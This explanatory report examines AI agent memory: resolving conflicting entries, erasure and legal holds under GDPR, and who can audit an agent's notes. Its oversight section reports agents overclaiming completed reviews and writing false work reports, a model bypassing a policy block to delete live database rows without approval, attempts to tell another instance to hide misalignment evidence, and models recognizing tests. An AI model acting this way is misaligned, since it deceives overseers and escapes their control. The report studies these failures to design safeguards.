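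In a further test, the researcher replaced correct labels with wrong ones at random. Removing entries labeled outdated, which had raised scores by 19 to 23 points, then lowered them by about 18. With a fifth of the relevant labels wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 still gained 18 points if the mistakes left outdated entries in place, but only about 5 if they removed current ones. Removing current entries did more harm because the model can't use a missing entry, whereas it can sometimes ignore an extra one.

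Keeping every entry and adding labels wasn't safe either. When about 39 percent of the labels were wrong, GPT-4o-mini scored 12 points lower with labeled entries than with unlabeled ones, because it relied on the labels. These errors were random, while a real system's errors would follow some pattern, so the figures don't show what error rate would be harmful in practice. They are still a reason for operators to check a system's labels on their own data before letting it hide any entries.

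### Conflicts with no right answer

All of these tests assume that one answer is correct. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, collected 541 conflicts for which the memory doesn't contain enough information to decide. They come in three kinds:

- In 193, a preference depends on the situation, and the question doesn't mention the situation.
- In 121, the user keeps changing their behaviour, for example by starting an exercise routine, giving it up and trying again.
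- In 227, sources such as an official record and the user's own account disagree, and nothing shows which one should count.

The researchers tried a simple rule on each kind of contradiction. When a habit has reversed several times, taking the newest entry picks only one phase of it. Majority vote doesn't suit preferences that depend on the situation, because a preference recorded less often can still be right. The votes were also often close, with a tie in 28 percent of cases and a margin of at most one entry in 72 percent. A fixed ranking of sources always picks a winner, even when the winning source has no authority on the matter. The scoring rewards answers that admit uncertainty and ask good questions, so rules that always choose were bound to score badly. But the problem with these rules would remain under any scoring, because the memory doesn't contain the information needed to choose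 correctly.

Models handled the conflicts better than the rules did, but not well. The best of five models scored below 15 out of 20 when given all the relevant entries. The models usually described the disagreement accurately, then gave firmer advice than the conflicting entries justified. All five scored lowest on asking the question that would have resolved the conflict. For example, an assistant might note that a client sometimes wants invoices by post and sometimes by email, then email the invoice without asking which the client wants.

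The choice of memory system also mattered. Yang and colleagues had four systems build a memory from conversations containing the same conflicts. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 92 percent of cases, Mem0 in 69 percent, and A-Mem and MemOS in under half. When a system stores only one side of a dispute, the agent answers confidently, with no sign that another side existed. MemOS had the best average in Tao and colleagues' test, where every question had a right answer, so a system that is good at choosing the correct side of a dispute may be poor at preserving both sides.

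The researchers also tried having the model decide what to do before answering. It could commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask the user, recommend checking a source, postpone the decision or suggest a trial that is easy to undo. They told it to choose the least cautious option that the evidence supported, and to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o gave better answers this way, while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved in some respects and got worse in others. The method is promising, but it relies on the model following the instruction to be careful about harmful mistakes.

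### Who should settle which conflict

Code should settle a conflict when the fact can have only one value at a time, the entries have reliable dates, and everyone agrees who can set the value. An order's status and the owner's approval limit both meet these conditions. If the owner sets her limit to 5,000 euros in March and 3,000 in June, the June figure applies, and neither the agent nor a memory service needs the power to decide otherwise. Most of the design work is choosing which fields to treat this way and who may change each one.

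A model is more useful for detecting conflicts between memories than for resolving them. Code won't connect a broken leg with a cycling commute, or identify "the printer" and "Hartmann Druck" as the same supplier. A model can, and it can also recognize that a client's two preferences apply on different occasions. This can be done by the working agent, a memory service or a background job, and the evidence doesn't clearly favor one of these. Keeping the old entry in the store, marked as superseded or disputed, matters more than which of them decides, because these judgments are often wrong and wrongly removing an entry does more harm than wrongly keeping one.

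A model could settle many low-stakes conflicts by itself. If it wrongly decides that a client now prefers short emails, the client gets a few short emails, and the model corrects the entry when the client complains.

The owner should resolve a contradiction if a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, or if the answer isn't in the memory. The supplier's account meets both conditions. Reasoning about the two entries won't show which account belongs to the supplier, but calling the number on file will. Only the person concerned can answer some other questions, such as whether a client who keeps switching between post and email has a preference at all.

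The assistant can hold such questions until the answer affects something it is about to do, so that the owner gets few enough to read properly. Two versions of a former contact's job title can stay in the store for years before anyone needs the right one. The supplier's account must be settled before the next invoice is due, so the assistant should ask a few days ahead, while the owner still has time to call.

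## Keeping and deleting

On 2 June, a former client asks the company to delete his data. The owner could quickly find and erase the note about him in the office assistant's memory, but his details would probably survive in other notes the assistant wrote from it. The law may also require her to keep some records about him.

### Expiry, supersession, release, purge and legal hold

| Operation | What happens to the entry | Example |
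|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Software stops using it, or erases it, on a set date | A login code that works for ten minutes |
| Supersession | A newer entry replaces it, but it stays on record | A supplier's old account number, after a confirmed change |
| Release | Searches no longer return it, but it still exists | Notes on a finished project |
| Purge | Software erases it so that nobody can retrieve it | The former client's home address |
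| Legal hold | Nobody may erase it until the hold ends | Emails about an invoice in a lawsuit |

Of these, only a purge, or an expiry date that triggers one, removes the client's address. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the usual method of forgetting is decay, which lowers an entry's rank as it ages. The right query can still retrieve the entry. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every version of an entry for auditing and leaves outdated ones out of normal searches. That suits an old account number, but the company would still have the client's address.

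An opinion post, *Your Agent's Memory Should Expire by Default*, argues that most new memories should have an expiry date and become permanent only after repeated confirmation. It suggests minutes to hours for task state, days to weeks for observations about how work went, and longer for user preferences. This default is sensible for observations, since an agent makes so many of them, but it would be bad for the owner's payment rule, which matters as much in its third year as in its first. For a rule like hers, the expiry date should prompt a review and leave the rule in force.

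Software can also drop entries that the agent rarely uses. *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) scored the entries in a graph memory by how recently and how often the agent had used them, how many links they had and how old they were. One pass removed 9.8 percent of the 27,021 entries. The agent's answers matched the wording of the reference answers as well as before, and their correctness, as judged by a model, fell by 1.6 points, which could be chance. An operator can probably clear some clutter this way. But the company may still need an entry that the agent uses only once a year, such as a tax deadline, and how often an entry is used has no bearing on the client's request.

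### Tracing the client's details

Suppose the client is Jürgen Weiß. In March he emailed the company his new address and asked for paper invoices. The assistant saved a note about this, later used the note in a summary of clients' preferences, and then drew a general lesson from the summary. If the store records what the model could see each time it wrote an entry, the operator can trace the email to the note, the summary and the lesson.

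| Copy | How the operator finds it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Email 1873, with his address | Search for his name | Purge |
| Note 61: "Jürgen Weiß wants paper invoices", with his address | Link from the email | Purge |
| Two older versions of note 61 | Version history | Purge |
| Note 88: "Weiß, Okafor and Lindqvist want paper invoices" | Link from note 61 | Rewrite from the notes about the other two |
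| Note 102: "Older clients tend to want paper invoices" | Link from note 88 | Withdraw, and rewrite only if other clients support it |
| Search index entries for these notes | Stored with each note | Purge |
| Last night's backup | A separate list of backups | Let it expire soon, and repeat the deletion after any restore |
| Invoice 118 | The company's accounts | Keep for as long as tax law requires |

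A search for his name would not find note 102. It is debatable whether that note has to be deleted, because a statement about older clients in general isn't obviously his personal data. But if he is one of only two older clients, the note still reveals something about him.

Commercial chatbots have the same problem. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) describes a user who removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain the fact but later referred to it, because the fact was still in the chat history. She found similar failures in ChatGPT and Gemini and reported them to the companies.

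In another of her examples, a user tells a model that they live in Paris. Deleting the two messages that mention Paris isn't enough, because two later replies still make the location easy to work out. Ohrimenko therefore defines the deletion of a message m as the removal of a whole set of messages:

D(m) = {m} ∪ D(m′) for every reply m′ that the model wrote with m in its context

The set contains the message, every reply the model wrote while it could see that message, every reply it wrote while it could see one of those replies, and so on. A short context window doesn't prevent this spread. When the model could see only the latest five messages, the user's location still reached the eighth message through the fourth.

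Current memory services don't follow these links. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems, including Mem0 and Zep, after someone had deleted or corrected a source or changed a tool's interface. Between 70 and 94 percent of the affected entries remained available to the agent.

Their system first withdraws every affected entry, then rebuilds what it can. If it rebuilt first, the assistant could keep using the client's address until the rebuilding finished. With complete lineage, withdrawal leaves nothing exposed by design, so how much the system could restore is more informative. After deletions, it restored 22 percent of the entries it classified as repairable in one benchmark and 5 percent in the other. Many of the rest could not be rebuilt without the deleted source.

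### The cost of erasing everything derived from a source

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured what survives when an operator deletes only the original message. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a small Qwen model summarize the conversations and extract facts from them. Then they deleted the 71 messages and searched everything left, as a thief with all the files and current keys could.

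After ordinary deletion, 70 of the secrets could still be recovered. Encrypting each message under its own key and destroying the key still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied the secrets into notes that had their own keys. In a separate run with Mem0, the service deleted 20 memories on request, but six secrets remained in a history table that keeps the text of deleted memories.

Linera, the researchers' own system, left none of the 71 secrets recoverable. It gives each message a key, and each note a key that software computes from the keys of everything the model could see while writing it. Destroying the key to the client's email makes the email unreadable, along with every note whose key depends on that one. Nobody has to find those notes, and the method works on backups that the company can't edit.

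The drawback is that Linera also destroys notes that merely had the email in view. If someone deletes a random fraction p of all messages, a note based on f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If 1 percent of messages are deleted, a note based on 4 messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving, and one based on 180 has a 16 percent chance. The test results fit this pattern. Deleting 1 percent of the messages destroyed 73 percent of the model's notes when it summarized whole sessions and could see earlier summaries, but only 3.8 percent when it wrote from four messages at a time.

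Rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages restored the accuracy of the agent's answers. With session summaries, this took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. The agent also gave better answers with notes written from four messages, even before any deletion, so an operator who expects erasure requests has two reasons to keep the writer's context small. However, the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and a frontier model might use a long context better.

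A looser rule, which counted only the three most similar items as a note's sources, saved far more notes but left the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets readable. An operator who needs to promise complete erasure therefore has to use the stricter rule and lose more notes.

No such scheme can erase a fact that also appears in another message, or a copy that has left the system. If Weiß gave his address in two emails, someone has to find both. Removing a fact from a model's weights doesn't help either if the memory store still contains it. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested six models trained to forget certain facts. Five of them answered questions about those facts better when connected to a memory store.

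### Finding the right entries to delete

Lineage links are useful only once the operator has found where to start. Weiß may appear as "Juergen Weiss", "J. Weiss" or customer K-204, and the store may also have notes about a different customer, K-2041.

ForgetEval, a benchmark released in June 2026, tests whether memory systems remove the right entries on command. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, Yang (2026) ran 13 system configurations on 385 deliberately difficult cases in ten categories. Yang is affiliated with DeepLethe, and one of the systems, LETHE, is the paper's own reference implementation.

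Each case stores some facts, issues commands to supersede, release or purge them, and then runs a search. The system passes if its top ten results contain everything that should remain and nothing that should be gone. Software checks this by looking for exact strings. A pass shows only that the search no longer returns the removed facts, which may still exist in files or backups.

The main comparison is between three places for a language model:

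- With no model, software finds the entries to change by matching words or comparing embeddings.
- With a model at writing, the model extracts facts or adds labels when an entry arrives.
- With a model at deletion, the model works out which entries a command refers to, and ordinary code makes the change. Searches work as before.

The table counts a test as failed if the system lacked the operation it required.

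| Arrangement | Share of the 385 cases passed |
|---|---|
| No way to delete | MemPalace 0% |
| No model | Mem0 68%, LETHE 63%, LangGraph 63% |
| No model, embeddings only | Letta 53%, OpenMemory 49% |
| Model at writing | A-Mem 57%, Mem0 44% |
| Model at writing, which turns text into a graph | HippoRAG 8%, Graphiti 4% |
| Model at deletion | LangGraph 93%, LETHE 92%, Letta 61% |

Graphiti rewords what it stores, but the test looks for exact strings, so Graphiti's score is a poor measure of how well it deletes. HippoRAG failed every case that required recognizing different written forms of a name or identifier as the same thing.

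Mem0 and LETHE each ran with and without a model, so the category results show what the model changed.

| What makes the case difficult | Mem0, no model | Mem0, model at writing | LETHE, no model | LETHE, model at deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text to remove also appears inside an unrelated entry | 89% | 67% | 92% | 100% |
| Two identifiers begin the same way | 31% | 0% | 82% | 79% |
| The new fact uses different words from the old one | 82% | 0% | 82% | 82% |
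| One fact is the negation of another | 95% | 52% | 95% | 95% |
| Several dated facts replace each other | 100% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Two people share an attribute | 95% | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| One sentence contains two facts | 0% | 8% | 0% | 78% |
| The same identifier is written differently | 47% | 100% | 5% | 92% |
| The same name appears in two languages or scripts | 55% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A fact changes and later changes back | 92% | 10% | 92% | 92% |

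LETHE's fixed rules match words, so they usually miss an identifier written with different spacing or punctuation. They also can't change half a sentence and keep the other half. Adding a model at deletion fixed most of these failures. LETHE passed 109 more cases with the model, and 102 of them were in the three categories where it had scored 5 percent or less without one.

Using the model did not improve LETHE's results with identifiers such as K-204 and K-2041. This is partly due to the scoring: a correct deletion of K-204 can be counted as a failure because the text "K-204" still appears inside "K-2041". Another model reviewed a sample of the failures from LETHE running without a model and attributed all seven in this category to that flaw.

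A model that processes facts as they are written to memory can do better than Mem0's did. Mem0's model often linked a new fact to the old one and kept both, but Mem0's prompt wasn't designed for that model. A-Mem also uses a model when writing to memory, and it passed at least 82 percent of the cases with reworded, dated or restored facts.

Yang credits the model that runs when a memory is written with recognizing the same identifier in different spellings, but similarity search may be enough for this. Letta passed every such case in this test with embeddings alone. However, it failed every case in which two identifiers began the same way. A search loose enough to match "k 204" with "K-204" can easily pick up K-2041 too, and a purge based on it would delete the wrong customer's records.

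The gains were smaller on 77 cases written by four outside contributors. Using a model at deletion raised LETHE's score from 34 to 45 percent and LangGraph's from 32 to 51 percent. Both systems still passed all eight cases with differently written identifiers. LETHE passed none of the eight cases with names in different languages or scripts, though it had passed all 38 of Yang's. Some outside cases had flawed scoring, and in others the command was too broad. One command about a person's "primary browser" matched three entries, and the systems deleted all of them, including the one they should have kept.

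DeepSeek-V3 wrote most of the original cases and was also the model used at deletion, which could have given it an advantage. But the improvement was larger on the 132 handwritten cases. The choice of model mattered a great deal. Qwen2.5-72B raised both stores only to about 76 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B didn't answer in the required format, so the systems fell back on their fixed rules.

LangGraph's simple store did about as well as LETHE, both with and without the model, so the results don't favor Yang's own product. Model fees for all 385 cases came to about $0.17. Each case took 2.3 seconds with the model, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for LETHE alone. That delay hardly matters for a request that a company has weeks to answer.

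### Requests made in conversation

ForgetEval sends its commands straight to the memory system. A user is more likely to tell the agent, "Please forget my old address." In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 135 such requests into long conversations and tested six memory systems, as well as models that could see the whole conversation.

A system passed only if it stopped revealing the information even when asked trick questions, kept unrelated facts, and could still learn similar new ones. The researchers also ran each conversation without the request, so a system got no credit for "forgetting" something it had never stored. LangMem did best, passing on 2 of the 135 requests (1.5 percent). Most systems passed on none.

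This is a strict measure, because one wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails the whole request. But the separate scores were poor too. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 stopped giving the information in response to 8.5 percent of direct questions, and LangMem in response to 37.9 percent. LangMem also lost much of what it should have kept, correctly answering only 20 percent of the questions about unrelated facts.

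In most of these systems, the request never led to a deletion. A basic search system stored "forget my address" as another message. The same product might well delete an entry if the user pressed a button or the operator called its delete function. A company should therefore give people a deletion form and have the agent direct them to it when they ask in chat.

### What the law requires

Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, and it must be able to show that it complies. The possibility that an assistant might find the data useful one day is a weak purpose. The company needs a retention period for each kind of record, including the raw logs that improve an agent's answers.

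Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" in some cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data or has lost its legal basis for using it. Article 12 normally gives the company a month to respond. Exceptions include data the company needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or national law. Weiß can therefore have his address removed from the assistant's notes, while the company keeps his invoices for the tax authorities.

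Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An assistant that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants generally would be.

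Courts can also order a company to keep data. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

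On 9 October 2025, Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. For more than four months, OpenAI had not erased what many users deleted, and those users' conversations contained no information that ChatGPT could have used to explain why.

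### When the company must both keep and delete

Suppose Weiß is also disputing an invoice, and the company's lawyer puts a hold on everything related to the dispute. His request to delete his data covers some of the held emails. If the company has only one store, it must either ignore his request or destroy evidence.

With separate stores, the company can stop using his data without destroying it:

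1. Software immediately withdraws all his details from the assistant's working memory.
2. It copies the material under the hold to an archive that the lawyer can open and the assistant can't search.
3. It purges the withdrawn notes, their old versions and their search index entries, as well as any other data about him that the company has no reason to keep.
4. When the lawyer lifts the hold, software purges the archived material unless another duty to keep it still applies.

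Article 18 of the GDPR has a similar arrangement. In certain cases, a person can have a company restrict their data, which means the company may store it but can use it only for a few purposes, such as legal claims.

Moving data to an archive doesn't erase it. The company needs a valid reason for each item it keeps there. A foreign court order may not be enough, because Article 17's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law. A company facing a US order would need to rely on another exception, such as the one for legal claims.

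An operating log needs different treatment, because a log that nobody can alter conflicts with a duty to erase. The company can keep most personal details out of it. A line such as "session 140 read note 61 and sent email 2301" remains useful to investigators after software has purged the note and the email. The note's number may still count as personal data while the company can connect it to Weiß, so even this log should have an end date. If the log must contain his words, the company can encrypt them under a separate key and destroy the key later, as Linera does.

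### What the agent can contribute

An agent shouldn't have the final say on retention, even if it has excellent judgment about its work. Whether the company may erase Weiß's emails depends on tax law, the lawsuit and the lawyer's instructions, and the assistant may not know about any of them. The request could also come from someone else with access to his mailbox who wants to destroy evidence of a debt, so the company has to confirm who is asking.

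The agent also can't reach every copy, because backups and old versions are usually outside its control. Its report that it has forgotten something is weak evidence, as Ohrimenko's Copilot example shows. The owner needs confirmation from the software that carried out the purge, followed by test searches in each store.

Retention periods, holds and purges belong in software that follows the owner's rules. That software should refuse a purge request from anyone while a hold applies. An agent can still suggest expiry dates for its own notes, since it may know, for example, that a workaround will be useless after Friday's software update. It can also discard notes it no longer needs, because the owner can restore them.

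When someone requests erasure, the agent is most useful for finding what the request covers. It can search for "Juergen Weiss" and "J. Weiss", and recognize him in a note about "the client who moved to Lindenstraße". It can also rewrite note 88 from the notes about the other two clients, so the company keeps their preferences when it deletes his.

The agent should list its matches before anything is deleted. Software can then delete the entries with his exact customer number, along with any entries derived from them, and hold the uncertain ones until the owner has reviewed them. She may have to read a dozen lines to see that K-2041 is a different customer, but that is much easier than reconstructing that customer's records after they've been deleted.

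## Who can inspect, correct and answer for the memory

Suppose the office assistant checked 60 invoices in May and saved the note "Compared all 60 invoices with their contracts; no problems found". In July, the owner discovers that one supplier has been overcharging her since April, and she has to find out what the assistant did. The note is the easiest record to read, but it is the assistant's account of its own work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* that users often see only an agent's final report, so they may not know what happened even though the agent does.

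### How accurately agents report their own work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 12 models file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and asking them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fit in the models' context windows. Software counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

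The agents left at least one file unread in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80 percent of those incomplete reviews, they claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files. That share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Software measured what the agents had read, but a model classified their claims, so some of those labels may be wrong. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file. The assistant's note about 60 contracts could hide an overcharge in the same way.

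False reports are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. In 37 percent of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. In one session, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every command meant to create the tables.

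Neither study shows that the agents meant to deceive anyone. An agent can lose track of which files it opened, or assume that a fix works because it should. The resulting note is as unreliable for the owner as a deliberately false one.

Some models are much better than others at admitting failures. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an evaluation in which models summarized coding work that had partly failed. Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic cautions that the models were summarizing work they hadn't done, and that the transcripts were shorter than many real ones. The evaluation may also have been easier than a file review, because failed tests are visible in a transcript, but someone has to check to notice that a file was never opened.

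There is less evidence about false accounts in lasting records. According to Forkast, a news site, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the model updating a research draft with the false claim that an equation had been computed and verified. Anyone who later relied on that draft would also be relying on that claim.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case in which a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database, and the model used a workaround without asking. Anthropic had a tool translate the model's internal activity into words. The output suggested that the model believed the user had approved the deletion, although the transcript contains no approval. The tool's readings come from an earlier version of the model and may be inaccurate. But if a model can mistakenly believe it has approval, it could also save a note saying so,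 and the model would have no reason to doubt that note in a later session.

These are single cases, and none of the sources measures how often agents save false accounts of their conduct in durable memory. The argument for keeping a separate record therefore rests mostly on studies of what agents report to users. It seems reasonable to apply those findings to notes, since the same models write both and people probably read notes less carefully.

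Notes can also carry instructions. METR (2026), an independent organization that tests AI models, reports that incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts to instruct another instance of a model to conceal evidence of misalignment. An agent that can write freely to a memory store could pass such instructions to later sessions. Operators may also not know about every shared record. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

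### Separating the work from the record

Bookkeeping has an old safeguard against this problem, called separation of duties. One person approves payments, another makes them, and a third compares the books with the bank statement. A bookkeeper who did all three could pay herself and record it as an invoice payment. Separating the duties also catches honest mistakes, because the bank's figures don't depend on what the bookkeeper thought she had done.

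When an agent writes the only record of its own actions, nobody can check that record independently. The software running the agent can fix this by logging every tool call automatically. Suppose an assistant's note says it compared 60 contracts in May. The owner could look up which contracts it opened that month. If the log contains only 41 of them, the note is false. Even if the log contains all 60, the assistant may have compared them badly, so the log can disprove the note more easily than confirm it.

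Software can do much of the comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's report, the log of the preceding work and guidance based on common kinds of false claim. It scored 93 percent on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when asked only to find unfaithful claims. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a similar procedure that treats a ticked checklist item as a fabrication if the work never happened. Agents often keep such checklists in their notes.

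Logs don't always show what an agent got wrong. Yang and colleagues examined 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong, but couldn't identify the error in 56 of them because the records didn't establish the state of the work. This will happen more often the more a task involves phone calls, paper documents or systems that keep no history.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions, recommends that an agent's description of itself come with evidence of the processes behind it. Work notes could follow the same rule. Each claim in the note about invoices could link to the tool calls that support it, and software could mark any claim without a link as the agent's unverified account.

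The separation also has to apply to the outside curator. *Write-Side Custody*, an August 2026 blog post, describes a gate that rejects a memory that a vendor is approved for regulated work, because the source is the vendor's own marketing page. A separate ledger, which cannot block anything, records the rejection and the reason. The post argues that a gate would be "unauditable" if it also wrote the only account of its decisions. For example, if a memory service wrongly rejects the owner's new approval limit, she needs a record that the service received it.

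Separation of duties works less well between copies of a model than between people. A dishonest bookkeeper has to persuade a colleague to take a risk, but two copies may make the same mistake without communicating. Favoritism seems to be a smaller problem. When Anthropic asked models to grade the safety of transcripts that it said were written by Claude or by another AI, Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference for Claude, and Opus 4.7 gave it at most 0.4 extra points out of 10. The test didn't measure whether models miss the same errors, so comparing the agent's note with the log is safer than asking a second model whether the note sounds right.

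### Memory and changing values

An accurate log shows what the agent did, but it can't guarantee that the agent will keep behaving as it did when the company tested it. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory can change an agent's effective values even if nobody retrains the model. The argument goes like this:

1. Agents that learn on the job are more useful than agents that don't, so developers will give them lasting memory.
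2. Such an agent will store conclusions about the world as well as facts about its tasks.
3. Some conclusions will change how it applies its values. For example, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems.
4. Tests of the model without those memories therefore don't show how the agent will behave once it has them.

The value in Herd's example keeps the same wording but covers different cases. The office assistant could change in a more ordinary way if its owner wants it to treat clients fairly and, after a few bad experiences, it saves the note "clients who dispute invoices are usually stalling". It may still try to be fair but take the next client's genuine complaint less seriously.

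In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent with this kind of self-directed long-term memory. Claude Code and other products now let agents save their own notes, so the premise has largely come true. The evidence that memory changes values was weaker. Herd mentioned chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and conversations between models that ended in radical statements, but had not studied either closely.

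A commenter called plex replied that this was one of the main reasons most current alignment efforts would "fall apart with future systems". Herd thought that went too far. The agent still has a language model at its core, so training and testing that model remain useful, but they probably leave a gap. Another commenter, Raphael Roche, felt that ChatGPT came to share his values as its memory filled up, while a third, gwern, saw no clear big benefits from the memory and some drawbacks. The model could have learned what Roche liked to hear without its values changing.

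Later experiments support a modest version of Herd's argument. When an agent chooses a quicker check because its user skims novels, as in Dabas and colleagues' stress test, its behaviour has changed since the operator approved it. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent has acquired new values, but the operator has to deal with the change whatever its cause.

There is also some evidence about how models represent their own notes. While Opus 5 was writing notes for future sessions, Anthropic's translation tool produced descriptions that included "self-preservation". The wording was descriptive and didn't express a wish to survive. Anthropic doesn't consider this concerning in itself but plans to keep watching for it. The finding isn't evidence that the notes changed the model's goals.

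If the assistant starts dismissing complaints, the operator can remove the note about stalling clients and rerun the same task to see whether the behaviour stops.

### Testing again as the memory grows

An October 2026 opinion article in Mint proposes setting aside some of an agent's original tasks and grading it on them repeatedly. The author, a technology consultant and venture capitalist, also recommends keeping the agent's mandate outside its memory, so that the mandate takes precedence if the two conflict. A replacement agent would receive the mandate and the lessons from the tests. The article presents this work as a business opportunity for Indian IT firms and reports no trial of the proposal.

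For the office assistant, the tests could work like this:

1. Before deployment, the owner writes tasks with known right answers, such as an invoice for 6,000 euros that needs her approval, and stores them where the assistant can't read them.
2. Each month, software makes a copy of the assistant's memory and runs the tasks with that copy, using simulated payments.
3. It runs the same tasks again with an empty memory.
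4. It deletes the copy, so that the assistant doesn't remember the tests.

Comparing the assistant's performance with and without its memory helps to find the cause of a decline. If it does worse only with its memory, something in the memory is probably responsible. If it does worse both ways, the model, its instructions or its tools may have changed.

The owner needs many tests to detect a rare problem. If a bad note makes the assistant skip her approval 5 percent of the time, 20 independent tests have a 36 percent chance of missing the problem (0.95^20). About 60 tests would reduce that chance to 5 percent. The tests also have to resemble real work closely enough for the assistant to retrieve the bad note.

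A capable model may also recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, showed Opus 5 real deployment data paired with an artificial reproduction. When prompted, the model told them apart 95 percent of the time. Without prompting, it rarely mentioned that it might be in a test, but the institute couldn't rule out that models act on such suspicions without mentioning them. Good results on held-back tasks are therefore weaker evidence than bad ones.

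### Why outside curators need checking too

The people who control the memory also have their own interests. In the earlier example, the owner approved a false bank account after calling the phone number in the email. Suppose the assistant had warned her that the phone number didn't match the one on file. If she can edit the log, she can delete the warning and blame the assistant.

As one protection, software can compute a short code, called a hash, from each day's log and send the hash to the company's accountant. If anyone later changes the log, its hash will no longer match the one the accountant has. The accountant doesn't have to read or store the log.

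The provider, which develops the model or hosts the memory, has similar conflicts. If a company claims that a faulty model caused its losses, the provider may hold the best evidence about its own product. Outside evaluators also depend on the provider. METR relied partly on OpenAI's willingness to share internal incidents. It also warned that future models that appear to behave much better might have learned to avoid detection, and that checking for this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

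A complete log protects the company in a dispute, but it also exposes everyone who appears in it. The assistant's log could include clients' complaints, staff illnesses and the owner's private messages. Frazier and Joseph (2025) ask in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* whether the developer, a future employer or outside software companies could read an agent's memories. They warn that memory could become "a permanent surveillance file". The company could limit the exposure by letting staff search a log of actions and keeping the full text in an archive that two people have to open together.

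People also can't review everything an agent saves. If the assistant writes 40 entries a day, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes the owner 20 minutes. With ten such agents, she would need more than three hours a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* criticizes OpenAI's advice that users should supervise an agent's work. It argues that many users wouldn't notice the agent overstepping until the damage was done, and that people buy capable agents to avoid supervising them.

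Frazier and Joseph expect that users asked to approve each memory might accept everything, as many do with website cookies. A user who takes more control can also get hurt. In one of their examples, someone concerned about privacy tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy, forgets the request, and later gets a lunch containing peanuts.

### What users can see, correct and take with them

Users can correct a memory only if they know about it. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, asked ChatGPT what it knew about the user's personal life. The answer didn't fully match the saved memories listed in the settings, so Joshi suggested that ChatGPT was also searching past conversations. In a comment on Herd's post earlier that year, gwern had reached a similar conclusion from users' experiments, and thought ChatGPT also used a written summary of the user.

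That was in July 2025, and ChatGPT's settings may have changed since. But the failed deletions that Ohrimenko reported in 2026 suggest the underlying problem persisted. A list of saved memories is useful for correction only if it includes everything the agent can retrieve, or at least a note of what is missing.

An agent may not follow a memory even when the user can see that it was saved. Joshi repeatedly asked ChatGPT to ask questions one at a time. The preference appeared among the saved memories, but ChatGPT didn't reliably follow it. Joshi also wanted to limit where a memory applies, such as using health information only in conversations about health. Turning memory off for every conversation was a poor substitute because it also removed the useful memories.

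Other people can also add to a user's memory. Frazier and Joseph give the example of a colleague telling an agent that "Jonathan prefers short replies to emails". Jonathan can't correct this entry unless he can see it and find out who supplied it.

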